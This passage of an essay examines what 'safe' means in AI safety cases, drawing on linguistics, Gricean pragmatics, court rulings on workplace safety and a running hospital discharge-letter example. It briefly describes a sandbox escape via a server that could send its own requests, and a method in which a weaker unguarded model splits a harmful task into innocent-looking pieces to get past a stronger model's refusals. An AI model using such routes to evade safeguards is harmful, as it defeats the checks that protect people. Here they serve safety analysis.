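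Commenters raised several objections to this. One asked readers to imagine the same rod in the same car in two worlds, only one of which has a safety standard for rods. The commenter argued that the car is equally safe in both. They thought it would be foolish to use the rod in the world without the standard, but because the driver would know less, not because the rod would be weaker.

Another pointed out that there is no standard for grizzly bears, but there is advice on how to behave around them and knowledge of how they usually act, and people can sensibly discuss when a bear is safe. A simple web page isn't unsafe just because its author never had it certified. If a system might kill 99% of life on Earth over ten years, almost everyone would call it unsafe without asking for a definition.

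A harder objection to answer was that engineers write standards to produce things that are safe in the ordinary sense. If it made no sense to call something unsafe before a standard existed, nobody could complain that a dangerous product had met the standard or that the standard was too weak.

Manheim replied that if someone calls a thing "qwrgz", he can't agree or disagree and can only ask what they mean. He thought the same was true of "safe" when developers used it without any idea of what they would call unsafe. As a commenter noted, that comparison goes too far, because people share some criteria for safety but none for "qwrgz". "Affordable" would have been a better comparison, because people know what the word means but can't tell whether a house is affordable without knowing who is buying.

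The example of mass death shows that "safe" has a shared meaning at the extremes. That is enough to show that a system is unsafe, which takes only one outcome that everybody would reject. Showing that a system is safe means ruling out every outcome that counts as unsafe, which requires knowing which outcomes those are. For example, being confident that the hospital's discharge letters will not cause mass death does not help a doctor decide whether to use them.

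A park ranger who tells hikers that a trail is safe from bears today has no written standard, but can say for whom it is safe, perhaps groups that stay on the path in daylight and carry no food. The ranger has these conditions in mind when calling the trail safe, and would have different ones in mind for a child alone at dusk.

Commenters also defended testing without a specification, citing the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that tried and failed to get GPT-4 to do dangerous things before its release. That failure is some evidence that it is hard to make GPT-4 do them, but the testers must have had particular dangerous things in mind, and the evidence concerns only those. One commenter, who admired the work, compared it to a car manufacturer showing that the entertainment system never steers the car off a cliff. A buyer would value that evidence but would also want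 to know about the brakes. If testers know which behaviours they were trying to provoke, the main claim of the safety case can specify those behaviours instead of using the word "safe".

By the end of the exchange, Manheim had accepted that some things are safe or unsafe whatever anybody knows about them. He suggested a different title, roughly that if nobody can reasonably claim a system is unsafe in some specific way, nobody can claim it is safe in that way either. His critic agreed more with this title, which, unlike the original, is about what people can claim rather than what systems are.

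### Being safe, saying so and relying on it

The exchange is easier to follow as three separate questions: whether the system is safe, whether anyone may assert that it is, and whether anyone may use that assertion in a document to justify a decision.

Once someone has chosen a meaning of "safe", whether a system is safe depends on the facts about it, even if nobody has written that meaning down. Manheim's critics were right about this. A regulator who rejects a safety case because it never defines "safe" has therefore found a fault in the document but learned nothing about the system. For the same reason, Buhl and colleagues' rule that a safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe is best read as a rule about who has to prove what.

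To *assert* that the system is safe, a speaker needs more than a lucky guess. Kaas and Habli treat the conclusion of a safety case as a claim to knowledge, which requires that the belief be true and that the speaker reached it by a process that reliably leads to true beliefs, such as reading and understanding the test results. They stress that this knowledge is fallible, because a speaker can have good grounds and still turn out to be wrong, in which case the speaker did not have knowledge. But a speaker who has no idea what would make the claim false cannot have reached it by a reliable process, since there is nothing for the process to check. Manheim's second title therefore applies here, because the speaker needs a definition, even if the speaker never states it.

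A document that supports a decision needs to state what "safe" means. The person who signs off the hospital's system may not have run the test, and the patients who bear the risk did not. If the project team meant only wrong doses and the medical director takes "safe" to cover missing allergies as well, the director will approve the system on the basis of a claim the team never argued for. This can happen without anyone lying, and the team may even have been entitled to its assertion. The requirement to state the meaning applies to documents like this one, and none of the objections about rods and bears removes it.

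### Definitions that rest on undefined words

The commenter who raised the rod example had a further objection, which also applies to documents. Suppose the author claims only that the rod is safe for a particular job in a car, because it meets the standard for that job. This holds only if the standard is reasonable, and nobody has defined "reasonable". Any definition the author gives will contain another undefined word. Since the author can't define every word, they need a reason for defining "safe" but leaving later words undefined.

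*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) considers computer-checked proofs that a program will never do something forbidden. Even such a proof is about a formal description of the system, and somebody still has to compare that description with the running system. The paper's example is a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, that failed in July 2026. Its testers had treated a server inside it as a place to download software packages, but the server could also be made to send requests of its own. A proof that the sandbox was safe under the testers' description would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

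Every definition stops at something undefined, but the author has a good reason to stop once the remaining vagueness can no longer change the verdict, and can often work out when that is. The hospital's test found no serious errors and was only just large enough to support its threshold with 95% confidence. Suppose the test had included one borderline letter, such as the one with slightly too much sedative, and two reviewers disagreed about it. If that letter counts as a serious error, the test supports only a rate below about one in 6,300, and the hospital's claim fails. The phrase "could put the patient back in hospital" is therefore too vague for this claim. It would be precise enough for a claimed rate below one in 1,000, because the hospital could have had 20 such letters, counted all of them as errors, and still passed.

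The hospital can deal with this without defining terms like "reasonable". It can decide before the test to count any letter on which the reviewers disagree as an error. Or it can give a senior pharmacist the final decision, so that whatever is left undefined depends on one person's judgement, which others can question.

Stating the definition also answers the complaint that people need the ordinary meaning of "safe" to criticise standards. They do need it, but they can apply it only to a definition they can see. The safety case outline that McDermid and colleagues reproduce has a place for the definition of "sufficiently safe" and for an attached, separate argument that the definition is acceptable, which critics of the threshold can attack directly.

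### Whether a model can be safe at all

So far "the system" has meant a model deployed in a particular setting. Developers more often want to say that a *model* is safe, before they know where anyone will use it. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that, with a few exceptions, one has to specify a context before one can "even meaningfully ask an AI safety question".

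The essay's main example is phishing, where a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be ordinary: it might remind the recipient of a deadline and ask them to click. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails. Disinformation poses a similar problem. A model that never produced a false sentence could still summarise true news stories for someone who then presents them misleadingly. The essay cites research that such true but misleading material did 50 times as much as outright falsehoods to increase vaccine hesitancy.

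The essay limits its claim in two ways. It is mostly about misuse, and it presents its argument as weaker for accidents and bias. It also allows that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them. The original version included intimate images made without consent in this group, but consent is a fact about the context, and the example was withdrawn after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person in the picture consented.

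Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied that May with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to improve safety by changing the model, and at other times by changing the system around it or the way people deploy it. He objected to blanket statements that rule out either approach.

The two pieces disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that training models to refuse harmful requests is useful. O'Keefe is writing about where to put a safeguard, while they are writing about what the word "safe" can describe, so both can be right. The hospital could make its letters safer by switching to a model that makes fewer mistakes, but whether patients come to harm would still depend on the clinician who checks the letter and the family doctor who reads it.

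Later contributions mostly held that the meaning of "safe" must be stated for the context. Roel Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to distinguish safety from reliability. Reliability, roughly how consistently a model does what it should, can be a property of the model alone. An unreliable model can be part of a safe system if something catches its errors before they do damage, and a very reliable one can carry out a malicious user's requests without error. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) applies the same idea to developers' safety frameworks, which cover the model and the controls around it. Restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can lower real-world risk, but it cannot by itself establish that anyone is safe.

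Another essay, *AI as systems, not just models*, goes further and argues that nobody ever tests a model on its own. A language model only assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. Before testing it, an evaluator has to decide how to prompt it and how to turn the probabilities into words, and may also give it tools. The same model will get different marks in mathematics if it has to answer at once, if it may reason step by step, or if it also has a calculator. Developers try many arrangements and report something close to the best result. If *S(m)* stands for all the systems that one could build on a model *m*, and *φ(s)* for the score of a system *s*, then

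> reported score of *m* ≈ the maximum of *φ(s)* over all *s* in *S(m)*.

This formula suggests that a model can still be called safe *for a class of contexts* if every system in the class, in its setting, stays below the threshold for harm. Safety is then a property of the model and the class together. The inability arguments in the 2024 papers are the extreme case, where the class contains every realistic setting.

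But the formula also shows why such claims are hard to support. Nobody can try every system in *S(m)*, so the highest score that testers find may be lower than the true maximum. On a mathematics benchmark, this only means underestimating the model's ability. But when the score measures ability to do harm, a safety case needs an upper limit on the danger, and testing gives only a lower one. *S(m)* also includes systems that combine several models, which makes it larger than it looks. The essay cites work by Jones and colleagues (2024) in which a weaker model without safeguards split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and passed them to a stronger model that would have refused the whole task.

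*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) adds that a few bad deviations can completely change the verdict on a model's safety. The relevant situations are those in which someone might realistically deploy the model and it could cause harm, which excludes very little. An unqualified claim that a model is safe therefore covers an enormous range of situations, only a few of which its author has tested.

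### One context or a class of them

General-purpose models often make it hard to state the context of use. The maker of a rod knows roughly what rods are for, but Lee and colleagues note that developers of language models discover many capabilities only after training, and that customers then find uses nobody had planned. Kaas and Habli observe that a system that telephones patients after cataract surgery could just as easily conduct almost any other routine clinical conversation. The developer of such a model could never write a safety case if it had to name one use, but a safety case that covered "any use" would mean very little.

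Other industries combine general safety cases with ones for specific uses. CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the European standard for the electronics in railway signalling, applies to systems for specific applications and also to generic products or systems that define "a class of applications". A manufacturer can therefore make the argument for a type of signalling equipment once, and not repeat all of it for every station. Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, still requires at least a safety case for the specific project, which may refer to a generic one where it exists.

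The car industry has a similar concept, the "safety element out of context". Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that a supplier can develop a component under ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard, without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier writes down justified assumptions about the car, such as its timing constraints, and derives the safety requirements from them.

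McDermid and colleagues are sceptical, from experience. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars that could be fitted in several layouts: one at every wheel, one on the rear axle plus one at each front wheel, one on the rear axle only, or one at each rear wheel only. Analysing all of these was more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than the motor had layouts, too many for anyone to list.

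The author has to define the class some other way, and the most promising way is by features that limit the harm. "Administrative uses in hospitals" is a poor class because it covers both canteen menus and discharge letters. "Uses in which a clinician checks every output against the patient's record before anyone acts on it" is better because it specifies the safeguard that keeps a wrong dose from reaching a patient, and it can still cover uses that nobody has thought of yet.

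The author then has to say how the claim applies across the class. Suppose a supplier sells the discharge-letter tool to 40 hospitals and finds no serious errors in 30,000 letters, 750 from each. If the claim concerns the average across all these letters, the evidence supports a rate below one in 10,000, as before. If the claim is that *each* hospital's rate is that low, 750 clean letters support only a rate below about one in 250. To reach one in 10,000 in every hospital by testing alone, the supplier would need about 1.2 million letters. It could test fewer if it could show that the hospitals are alike in the ways that affect the error rate, but the safety case would then depend on that evidence.

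For accidents, an average weighted by how often people use the system in each setting may be a fair summary of the total harm, even if it hides a high rate of harm at one hospital. An average doesn't work for misuse, because someone who wants to do harm will look for the setting with the weakest safeguards. A safety claim about misuse therefore has to hold for the worst setting in the class.

The class should also match what people will do, not only what the developer permits. Kettle manufacturers know that some customers will be tired and will not have read the instructions. A developer could define its class as "users who verify all outputs", and the claim might be true, but it would leave out many of the model's actual users.

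A deployer's safety case can start where the developer's ends. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) asks the writers of a safety case to record what is inside the boundary of the system they vouch for, what belongs to its environment, what is out of scope, and how the system can change during the period the claim covers. In its worked example, a company called RobotCorp uses a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp vouches for the agent as configured and treats the base model as part of the environment, which its case relies on but does not argue for.

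This division of labour is sensible if someone else has argued that the base model is safe, and that argument covers the relevant harms. McDermid and colleagues propose that a general argument about the model's capabilities and safeguards should support the argument about each system built on it. But the general arguments that developers make today are mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A hospital that relies on one of them for a system that writes discharge letters will find nothing in it about wrong doses, and will have to test for those itself.

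## What people infer from the word "safe" in ordinary English

People call things safe every day without defining the word, and their listeners usually understand them. The hospital might reasonably ask why its safety case needs a definition when a parent at the seaside doesn't need one.

### The child, the beach and the shovel

A parent watching a child dig in the sand could say "the child is safe", "the beach is safe" or "the shovel is safe". The sentences have the same grammar, but the child is the one who might get hurt, the beach is where it might happen, and the shovel is what might do it. In *Conceptual Blending and the Mind's Hidden Complexities*, the cognitive scientists Fauconnier and Turner (2002) use these sentences to argue that listeners interpret "safe" by imagining "scenarios of danger appropriate for the noun and the context", not by assigning the same property to all three.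 The same noun can also change roles. If a campaigner who has just defeated plans for a seafront hotel says "the beach is safe", the beach is what might have been harmed.

Fauconnier and Turner (2003), in *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning*, describe how a listener understands the label "dolphin-safe" on a tin of tuna. The listener combines the actual situation with a general idea of danger to imagine a case in which fishing crews harm dolphins, and "safe" expresses the difference between that case and the real one. The words alone do not show which role the animal has. In "shark-safe swimming" the sharks are the attackers, and "dolphin-safe diving" could describe divers who search for mines while dolphins protect them.

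Fauconnier and Turner came up with these readings themselves and did not test them on speakers. They probably go too far in denying that "safe" assigns a property, since a beach with no undertow is safe for a paddling child even if nobody has imagined a drowning. A simpler account is that the word leaves details unstated, such as who might be harmed and by what, and that listeners supply them by thinking of what could go wrong.

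But listeners can work out what "safe" leaves unsaid only if they know which danger the speaker means. A shopper who had never heard that tuna fishing harms dolphins might think "dolphin-safe" tuna was suitable for feeding to dolphins. People have fewer shared expectations about AI. "The model is safe" could mean that it will not help anyone build a weapon, or that nobody can steal its weights. With discharge letters, most people would at least think of the patient as the potential victim, although they might not think of the same mistake.

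### Completely safe, completely dangerous

Listeners also have to work out how much danger "safe" allows. Linguists have studied this question as part of their work on gradable adjectives, which describe qualities that come in degrees. Kennedy and McNally, in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005), represent each such adjective by a scale, which is a set of degrees ordered along a dimension such as height or cost. The scale for "full" has a top, since a glass cannot be fuller than full, but the scale for "tall" does not. "Completely" refers to the top of a scale, so it sounds natural with "full" and odd with "tall".

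In *Evaluative adjectives, scale structure, and being polite*, Bylinina and Zadorozhny give the example of a medical treatment, which can be "completely safe" but hardly "completely dangerous". They report the same pattern with "perfectly" and the reverse with "slightly", since things can be slightly dangerous but not slightly safe. The two adjectives run in opposite directions along the same scale, which has a limit at the safe end, where no danger remains, but no limit at the other end, because a danger could always be worse.

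This matters for the bare word because Kennedy and McNally argue that an adjective's scale affects the standard for applying it. What counts as "tall" depends on whether the speaker is comparing six-year-olds or basketball players. An adjective whose scale has an end usually takes that end as its standard, so a straight rod is one with no bend at all. If "safe" works like "straight", then

> "*x* is safe" is true if and only if the danger of *x* is zero.

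On this reading, "safe" means "completely safe", so nobody could truthfully use it to describe a discharge letter or much else in a hospital.

On its own, "safe" is probably less strict. Kennedy and McNally say that the rule has exceptions and that people use such adjectives loosely, for example by calling a large cinema "empty" when a few people are in it. One of their tests also counts against the strict reading. It sounds wrong to say that a paper is complete but its conclusion is still to be written, but fine to say that a film is interesting and could be more interesting. "This car is safe, but it could be safer" sounds like the remark about the film, while "This car is completely safe, but it could be safer" sounds like a contradiction. So the demand for zero danger seems to come mostly from "completely". The test is not decisive, because someone who calls a car safe and says it could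 be safer may be using "safe" loosely.

Rotstein and Winter may give a better account of "safe" in *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives*. They hold that a thing is safe if its danger is no greater than the "zero degree of danger", and that the context determines what counts as zero. They cite a similar point from the linguist Alan Cruse, that a knife clean enough for the kitchen may not be clean enough for surgery. Two towels can also both be clean although one is cleaner. In the same way, a car can be safe, in that it has no danger worth mentioning to someone about to drive it, even though a safer car exists.

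On their account, the standard for "dangerous" can be anywhere on the scale, which leaves room for things that are neither safe nor dangerous. Their example is a road with so many bumps that it is "almost dangerous". A careful driver could cope with it, but it is certainly not safe. So even in ordinary English, a batch of letters is not necessarily safe just because reviewers find nothing dangerous in it.

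Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, analysed these words in everyday language and found that people often use the comparative "safer". They take this as evidence against an all-or-nothing meaning, but it counts for less than they suggest, because people also compare how straight two rods are, and "straight" has an absolute standard. Two of their other findings matter more for a safety case. "Safe" has several common senses, which makes a single definition very difficult, and people rarely use "risk" with a numerical meaning. A reader who sees only the word "safe" is therefore unlikely to think of a rate such as one in 10,000.

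"Completely safe" is also ambiguous, since it could mean "with no danger at all" or "safe in every respect". "Safe" combines several dimensions, and Sassoon warns in *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives* that the usual tests need care with such adjectives. A letter that gives the correct doses but omits an allergy is safe in one respect only, and few people would call it safe without qualification.

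Ordinary speakers and engineers can therefore agree on how dangerous a system is but disagree on whether to call it "safe". The hospital might accept about four serious errors a year in return for faster letters, but a patient who heard about those errors might well say the letters were not safe.

### What members of the public have reported

There is little research on how people understand "safe", and the studies below are small. *Uncertainties and uncertain risks of emerging biotechnology applications* describes a workshop on biotechnology where technical researchers tended to think of safety in terms of how likely and how serious a hazard was. One participant said that, by contrast, "citizens understand safety as the absence of danger". That fits the linguistic evidence, but it is a participant's opinion, not a finding from asking citizens.

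When researchers in Dubai asked members of the public what a "safe drug" was, a few said it would do no harm even if someone took more than the dose in the leaflet (*General Public Views, Attitudes, and Experiences toward Drug Safety in Dubai*). A pharmacist who calls a drug safe means that it is safe at that dose, so people who acted on these participants' interpretation could poison themselves.

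*Stakeholders' Understanding of European Medicine Agency's COVID-19 Vaccine Information Materials* reports that the European Medicines Agency tested two statements about Covid-19 vaccines. One included a warning that no vaccine is "100% safe". The other avoided the word "safe" and said that the conditions for authorising vaccines aim to maximise benefits and minimise risks. In the survey across the EU, nine of 11 organisations of health professionals preferred the first statement, as did the two individual patients and consumers. In the regional survey, three of five patients and consumers and seven of 11 individual professionals preferred the second. The agency chose the first. Both samples were very small, and the surveys measured which wording people preferred rather than what they understood by it.

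None of these studies varied how a text used "safe" and measured what readers concluded. They give examples of people expecting more from the word than experts do, but they cannot show how common this is.

### What a speaker says and what a listener infers

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice offered an influential explanation of how people understand more than a speaker literally says. He proposed that people in conversation normally follow a *cooperative principle*, which means they contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. The principle covers four groups of maxims.

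- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, and be orderly.

People often break these maxims, but listeners assume that a speaker is following them unless they have reason to think otherwise, and they draw conclusions from that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of "Could you close the door?" The sentence is a question, but nearly all listeners work out that it is a request. Grice called a conclusion reached this way an *implicature*.

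Suppose the hospital's medical director asks whether the children's ward can use the discharge-letter system, and the project leader answers, "It's safe for adults." The director will probably infer that the leader does not know it to be safe for children, because a leader who knew that and wanted to help would have said so. But the leader has not said anything about children. The leader could add "and the children's results came back this morning, also clean" without contradicting the answer, whereas adding "but it often harms adults" would contradict it.

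From 1986, US federal law required the makers of smokeless tobacco to print a set of warnings in rotation, one of which read "This product is not a safe alternative to cigarettes." Kozlowski (2018), in *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning that smokeless tobacco...*, distinguishes the claim that the product is not safe from the claim that it is not safer than cigarettes. The warning states only the first, but a smoker could easily infer the second because the mention of cigarettes suggests a comparison. Evidence that smokeless tobacco causes disease supports the first claim but does not settle the second.

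Grice's maxims explain what people infer from a bare "the system is safe". They assume that the speaker has adequate evidence, even if they haven't heard any (quality), and knows of no exception important enough to mention (quantity). They also assume that the claim covers whatever danger they were worried about (relation), which varies from listener to listener.

### Good answers for one listener

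Kaas and Habli recommend using the maxims to structure conversations about the safety of AI and to judge their quality. They imagine several conversations about their breathing-tube system. In one, a clinician asks which patient features the machine uses, and the developer says they are mainly the ones a clinician would expect, such as how sedated the patient is and how the ventilator is set. Kaas and Habli consider this a good answer because it gives the information the clinician asked for. They think further detail, for example that the system does not use age, gender or ethnicity, might be irrelevant.

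In another conversation, a regulator asks why the system's inputs include ethnicity, gender and age. The developer replies that these were in the training data and were left in, and that analysis shows they have almost no influence on predictions. If both conversations concern the same system, the extra detail given to the clinician would have been at best misleading. This may be a slip in the paper, but it shows a difficulty with the approach, because the clinician could have left the first conversation satisfied and still have wrongly assumed that the system never received a patient's ethnicity.

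The regulator then asks whether a version without these features performs differently, and the developer admits that nobody has trained one. The developer also argues that removing the features would not reduce the risk of bias. Kaas and Habli think the developer can reasonably leave out the detailed reasons, since the regulator can ask for them. That is fair in a conversation, but someone writing a document has to anticipate the question and answer it there.

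Kaas and Habli also treat persuasion as the purpose of these conversations. They assume that the claim of safety is true and well supported, and ask how a speaker can best convince someone else of it. That suits a clinician explaining a properly tested machine to a patient. In their example, the clinician tells the patient that the machine only assists and that its predictions agree with the clinician's own judgement. This might well reassure the patient, but the clinician doesn't say how often the machine is wrong.

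In ordinary conversation, it is polite and usually sensible to assume that people have evidence for what they say. A regulator reads a safety case to find out whether its claim is true, and a regulator who made that assumption would take for granted what the safety case has to prove.

### Three readers of "it is safe"

Suppose that a patient, a clinician and a regulator all read that the hospital's discharge-letter system "is safe", with no further explanation. Nobody has tested what they would infer, but the maxims suggest something like this:

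| Reader | Likely inference from "it is safe" | What the hospital's test supports |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Nothing in my letter will harm me, and the hospital has checked this. | Serious dosing errors are rare in reviewed letters for adults. The test did not cover missing allergies or wrong appointments. |
| Clinician | I can rely on the draft, so a quick look is enough. | The reviewed letters were good when clinicians checked them as carefully as they did in the test. The test did not measure how good the drafts were. |
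| Regulator | The hospital has identified the hazards, set a limit for the risk and shown that the system stays within it. | The hospital has evidence about one hazard. The test does not show that it looked for others or justified a limit. |

The patient and the regulator may end up with false beliefs about the letters, but the clinician's inference can also make the letters less safe. If clinicians read "safe" as permission to skim, more wrong doses will reach patients, and a claim that was true when the hospital made it could become false because clinicians believed it. "Safe if you check every dose against the patient's record" is less likely to have this effect because it makes clear that safety depends on clinicians' checks.

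The hospital should write a separate explanation for each of the three readers, as Kaas and Habli's advice about relevance suggests, but all three must rest on the same claim. Otherwise, it could tell patients that the letters are safe because clinicians check them, and tell clinicians that they can save time because the letters are safe.

### Does ordinary usage excuse the author?

According to the argument from ordinary usage, competent speakers leave the details of "safe" unstated because their listeners can work them out. Adding a definition would often break the maxim of quantity by giving more information than anyone needs. A parent who answered "Is the beach safe?" with a list of injuries and probabilities would sound strange and might worry the other parents. On this view, an author who writes "the system is safe" is using the word as English speakers ordinarily do.

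This account of the beach is right, but it depends on the circumstances there. Both parents want the children to come home unhurt, and both can see the same waves. If one of them is unsure whether "safe" covers a child who cannot swim, asking takes a few seconds, and the other parent will still be there if the answer turns out to be wrong.

When a safety case has different kinds of readers, their purposes only partly overlap. They all want patients to avoid harm, but the supplier also wants to sell the system, the director wants to save doctors' time, and the regulator is looking for reasons to refuse. They also don't share a view of the situation, since a patient has never seen the test and a regulator may never have seen the ward. A regulator may be able to send the author questions before approval, but a patient usually can't, and an accident investigator can't once the project team has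 left.

Under the maxim of quantity, a writer should give as much information as the purpose requires. Strangers who have to judge a decision need the definition, so the maxim then counts against the argument. The definition adds only one sentence to a hundred-page document, which hardly makes it less concise.

Ordinary usage still matters because readers start from it, whether or not the author wants them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher J. L. Austin, who wrote that "ordinary language is not the last word" and that people can always improve on it, but that it is the first word. A hospital that knows some patients take "safe" to mean "no danger" can say plainly that a few letters will contain serious errors.

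English speakers are already more explicit when they write for strangers. A friend in the kitchen may say that a bowl is safe and point at the microwave. The manufacturer can't point, so it prints "microwave-safe" on the bottom.

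## How courts and statutes give "safe" a meaning

Legislators often use "safe" without defining it and leave a court to choose a meaning when somebody sues. In other laws, they define the word for one kind of product or tie it to what the public may expect. Safety case authors can learn from all three methods, although judges have powers that these authors lack.

### How much risk a safe workplace may have

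In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene, found in petrol and many solvents, causes leukaemia at high concentrations. OSHA could not estimate how many cases benzene caused at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen is safe, and to set the lowest limit that was technically feasible and would not ruin the affected industries.

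The law allowed OSHA to issue standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". The industry argued that OSHA's new limit on benzene exposure was neither, and the US Supreme Court struck the limit down in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since driving a car and breathing city air both carry some risk but few people would call them unsafe. He argued that a workplace is unsafe only if it exposes workers to a *significant* risk, and that OSHA had to find such a risk before it could act.

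Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant and act on it. He left OSHA to decide where to draw the line within that millionfold range. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. If the same people worked there for 45 years, that would be about one death per 2,000 workers, which is close to the risk in Stevens's second example.

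The comparison with driving supports less than Stevens concluded from it. People tolerate some risk before they call something unsafe, but they may not call it safe either, as with the bumpy road that is "almost dangerous". Drivers also choose their risk and get a journey in return, while refinery workers have less choice about the air they breathe.

Only three other justices joined this reading of "safe". Justice Rehnquist, who cast the deciding vote, thought that Congress had unconstitutionally left a basic choice about safety to the agency. Justice Marshall and three colleagues dissented, relying on another part of the Act, which required OSHA to ensure, as far as feasible, that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health". An early draft of that provision protected workers from *any* impairment, but it was narrowed after a senator asked what employers in Florida were supposed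 to do about mosquitoes.

Marshall accused Stevens of replacing the Act's instruction with his own policy, and of placing "the burden of medical uncertainty squarely on the shoulders of the American worker". But they agreed that facts can establish only the size of a risk, and that whether to tolerate it is partly a question of policy. Stevens did not decide whether OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits. A year later, the US Supreme Court upheld limits on cotton dust that OSHA had set without weighing them. In 1987 OSHA again adopted the benzene limit of 1 part per million, this time with estimates of the risk.

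The Factories Act 1961 required that every workplace "shall, so far as is reasonably practicable, be made and kept safe", and British judges had to decide whether the meaning of "safe" changes over time. Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory from 1971. Until 1989, the noise there averaged about 85 decibels over an eight-hour day, and it slightly damaged her hearing. A 1972 government code of practice set a limit of 90 decibels, about three times the sound energy of 85, but warned that this limit would not protect everyone.

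The Court of Appeal held that the factory had been unsafe, reasoning that what is objectively unsafe cannot change with time. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), three of the five UK Supreme Court judges disagreed. Lord Mance wrote, "There is no such thing as an unchanging concept of safety." He held that courts must judge safety by the general knowledge and standards of the time, and that an injury to one person does not prove that a workplace was unsafe. Mrs Baker's factory was safe by the standards of the 1970s and 1980s, which the code expressed.

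Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented. They accepted that "safe" does not mean free of every conceivable risk, so none of the five judges adopted the strictest reading. But Lord Kerr insisted that even a well-founded belief that a place is safe does not make it safe. The Solicitors Journal's *Safety is not an 'unchanging concept'* quotes a critic who made the same point more bluntly: "Safe means safe. You don't need a lawyer to tell you that."

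The dissenters have the better account of "safe", because whether the noise damaged people's hearing did not depend on what their employers knew. How much damage people will accept can change, and that seems to be most of what happened here. Lord Clarke noted that the science had scarcely changed since 1970, but that industry and regulators had changed their view of which risks they could disregard. But the majority had a reason to avoid the dissenters' reading. Breaking this section of the Act was a crime, and Lord Dyson thought it unreasonable to expose employers to prosecution for dangers they could not have foreseen.

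### "Reasonably practicable"

Lord Kerr answered that the Act already protected such employers with the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", which excuse them from precautions whose cost is out of proportion to the risk. In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), a miner had died in a roof fall caused by a geological flaw that nobody knew how to detect. The House of Lords held that propping up every roof in the mine was practicable but not *reasonably* practicable, because the danger was very rare and the props would have been expensive without giving complete protection.

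Judges disagree about how far out of proportion the cost must be. Lord Kerr required a gross disproportion between cost and risk. Lord Mance thought that even requiring a "substantial" disproportion added something not in the Act.

In such a claim, the worker must prove that the workplace was unsafe, and the employer must then prove that making it safe was not reasonably practicable. The majority used the word "safe" to decide what employers could be expected to know and do, which left Mrs Baker to prove that her employer had fallen short. If that question had come under "reasonably practicable", the employer would have had to explain why it did not hand out ear protectors. The trial judge had found that cost was never a good reason. (The majority thought that complying with the code would have been an excuse at that stage too.)

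A company could not rely on the code if it knew more than the code contained. Two larger employers in the same litigation understood by 1983 that noise below 90 decibels was harming some workers. The UK Supreme Court held that they should have acted by the start of 1985, five years earlier than the average employer had to. Lord Dyson added that a code may be no defence if lobbyists have weakened it or if it no longer reflects current science.

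### Statutes that define "safe"

Under the US food additive regulation (*Definitions*, eCFR), a substance is "safe" if competent scientists are reasonably certain that it "is not harmful under the conditions of its intended use". According to the regulation, nobody can establish absolute harmlessness with complete certainty. Officials must consider how much of the substance people will probably eat, how it adds to the effect of related substances in their diet, and what safety factors experts consider appropriate.

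The regulation on *Eligibility for classification as generally recognized as safe (GRAS)* also specifies that animal feed must be safe for both the animal that eats it and the people who eat food from that animal. With the label "dolphin-safe", shoppers have to infer who is protected.

The definition for additives specifies several of the details a main claim needs, including the conditions of use, who judges the evidence and how sure they must be. It leaves "harmful" and "reasonable" to judgement. It also defines safety by what scientists believe, so a substance could be legally safe today and turn out to cause cancer. An official who has to decide now can hardly do better. But a safety case that uses "safe" in this sense should say that the word means well-founded confidence, which can be mistaken.

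The hospital could not copy this definition, which lets a food scientist be slightly unsure whether an additive harms anyone. The hospital expects about four serious errors a year, so it is nearly certain that its letters will harm or endanger somebody. It needs a definition that sets an acceptable rate of harm or compares the letters with something else.

British law defines safety for self-driving vehicles by comparison. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "safely" if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", which on its own is circular. Section 2 of the Act, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), makes the transport secretary responsible for spelling out that standard in a set of principles. The principles must aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads that are safer than they would be without the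 vehicles.

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, proposed that the vehicles need only match "careful and competent" drivers. It argued that this already demands more than average driving, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and that nobody had defined a higher standard or shown how to measure one. But members of the public who discussed "careful and competent" in six workshops often found the phrase ambiguous. They supported the standard more once they understood that it was above average, and they tended to describe it by how a person drives rather than how often they crash.

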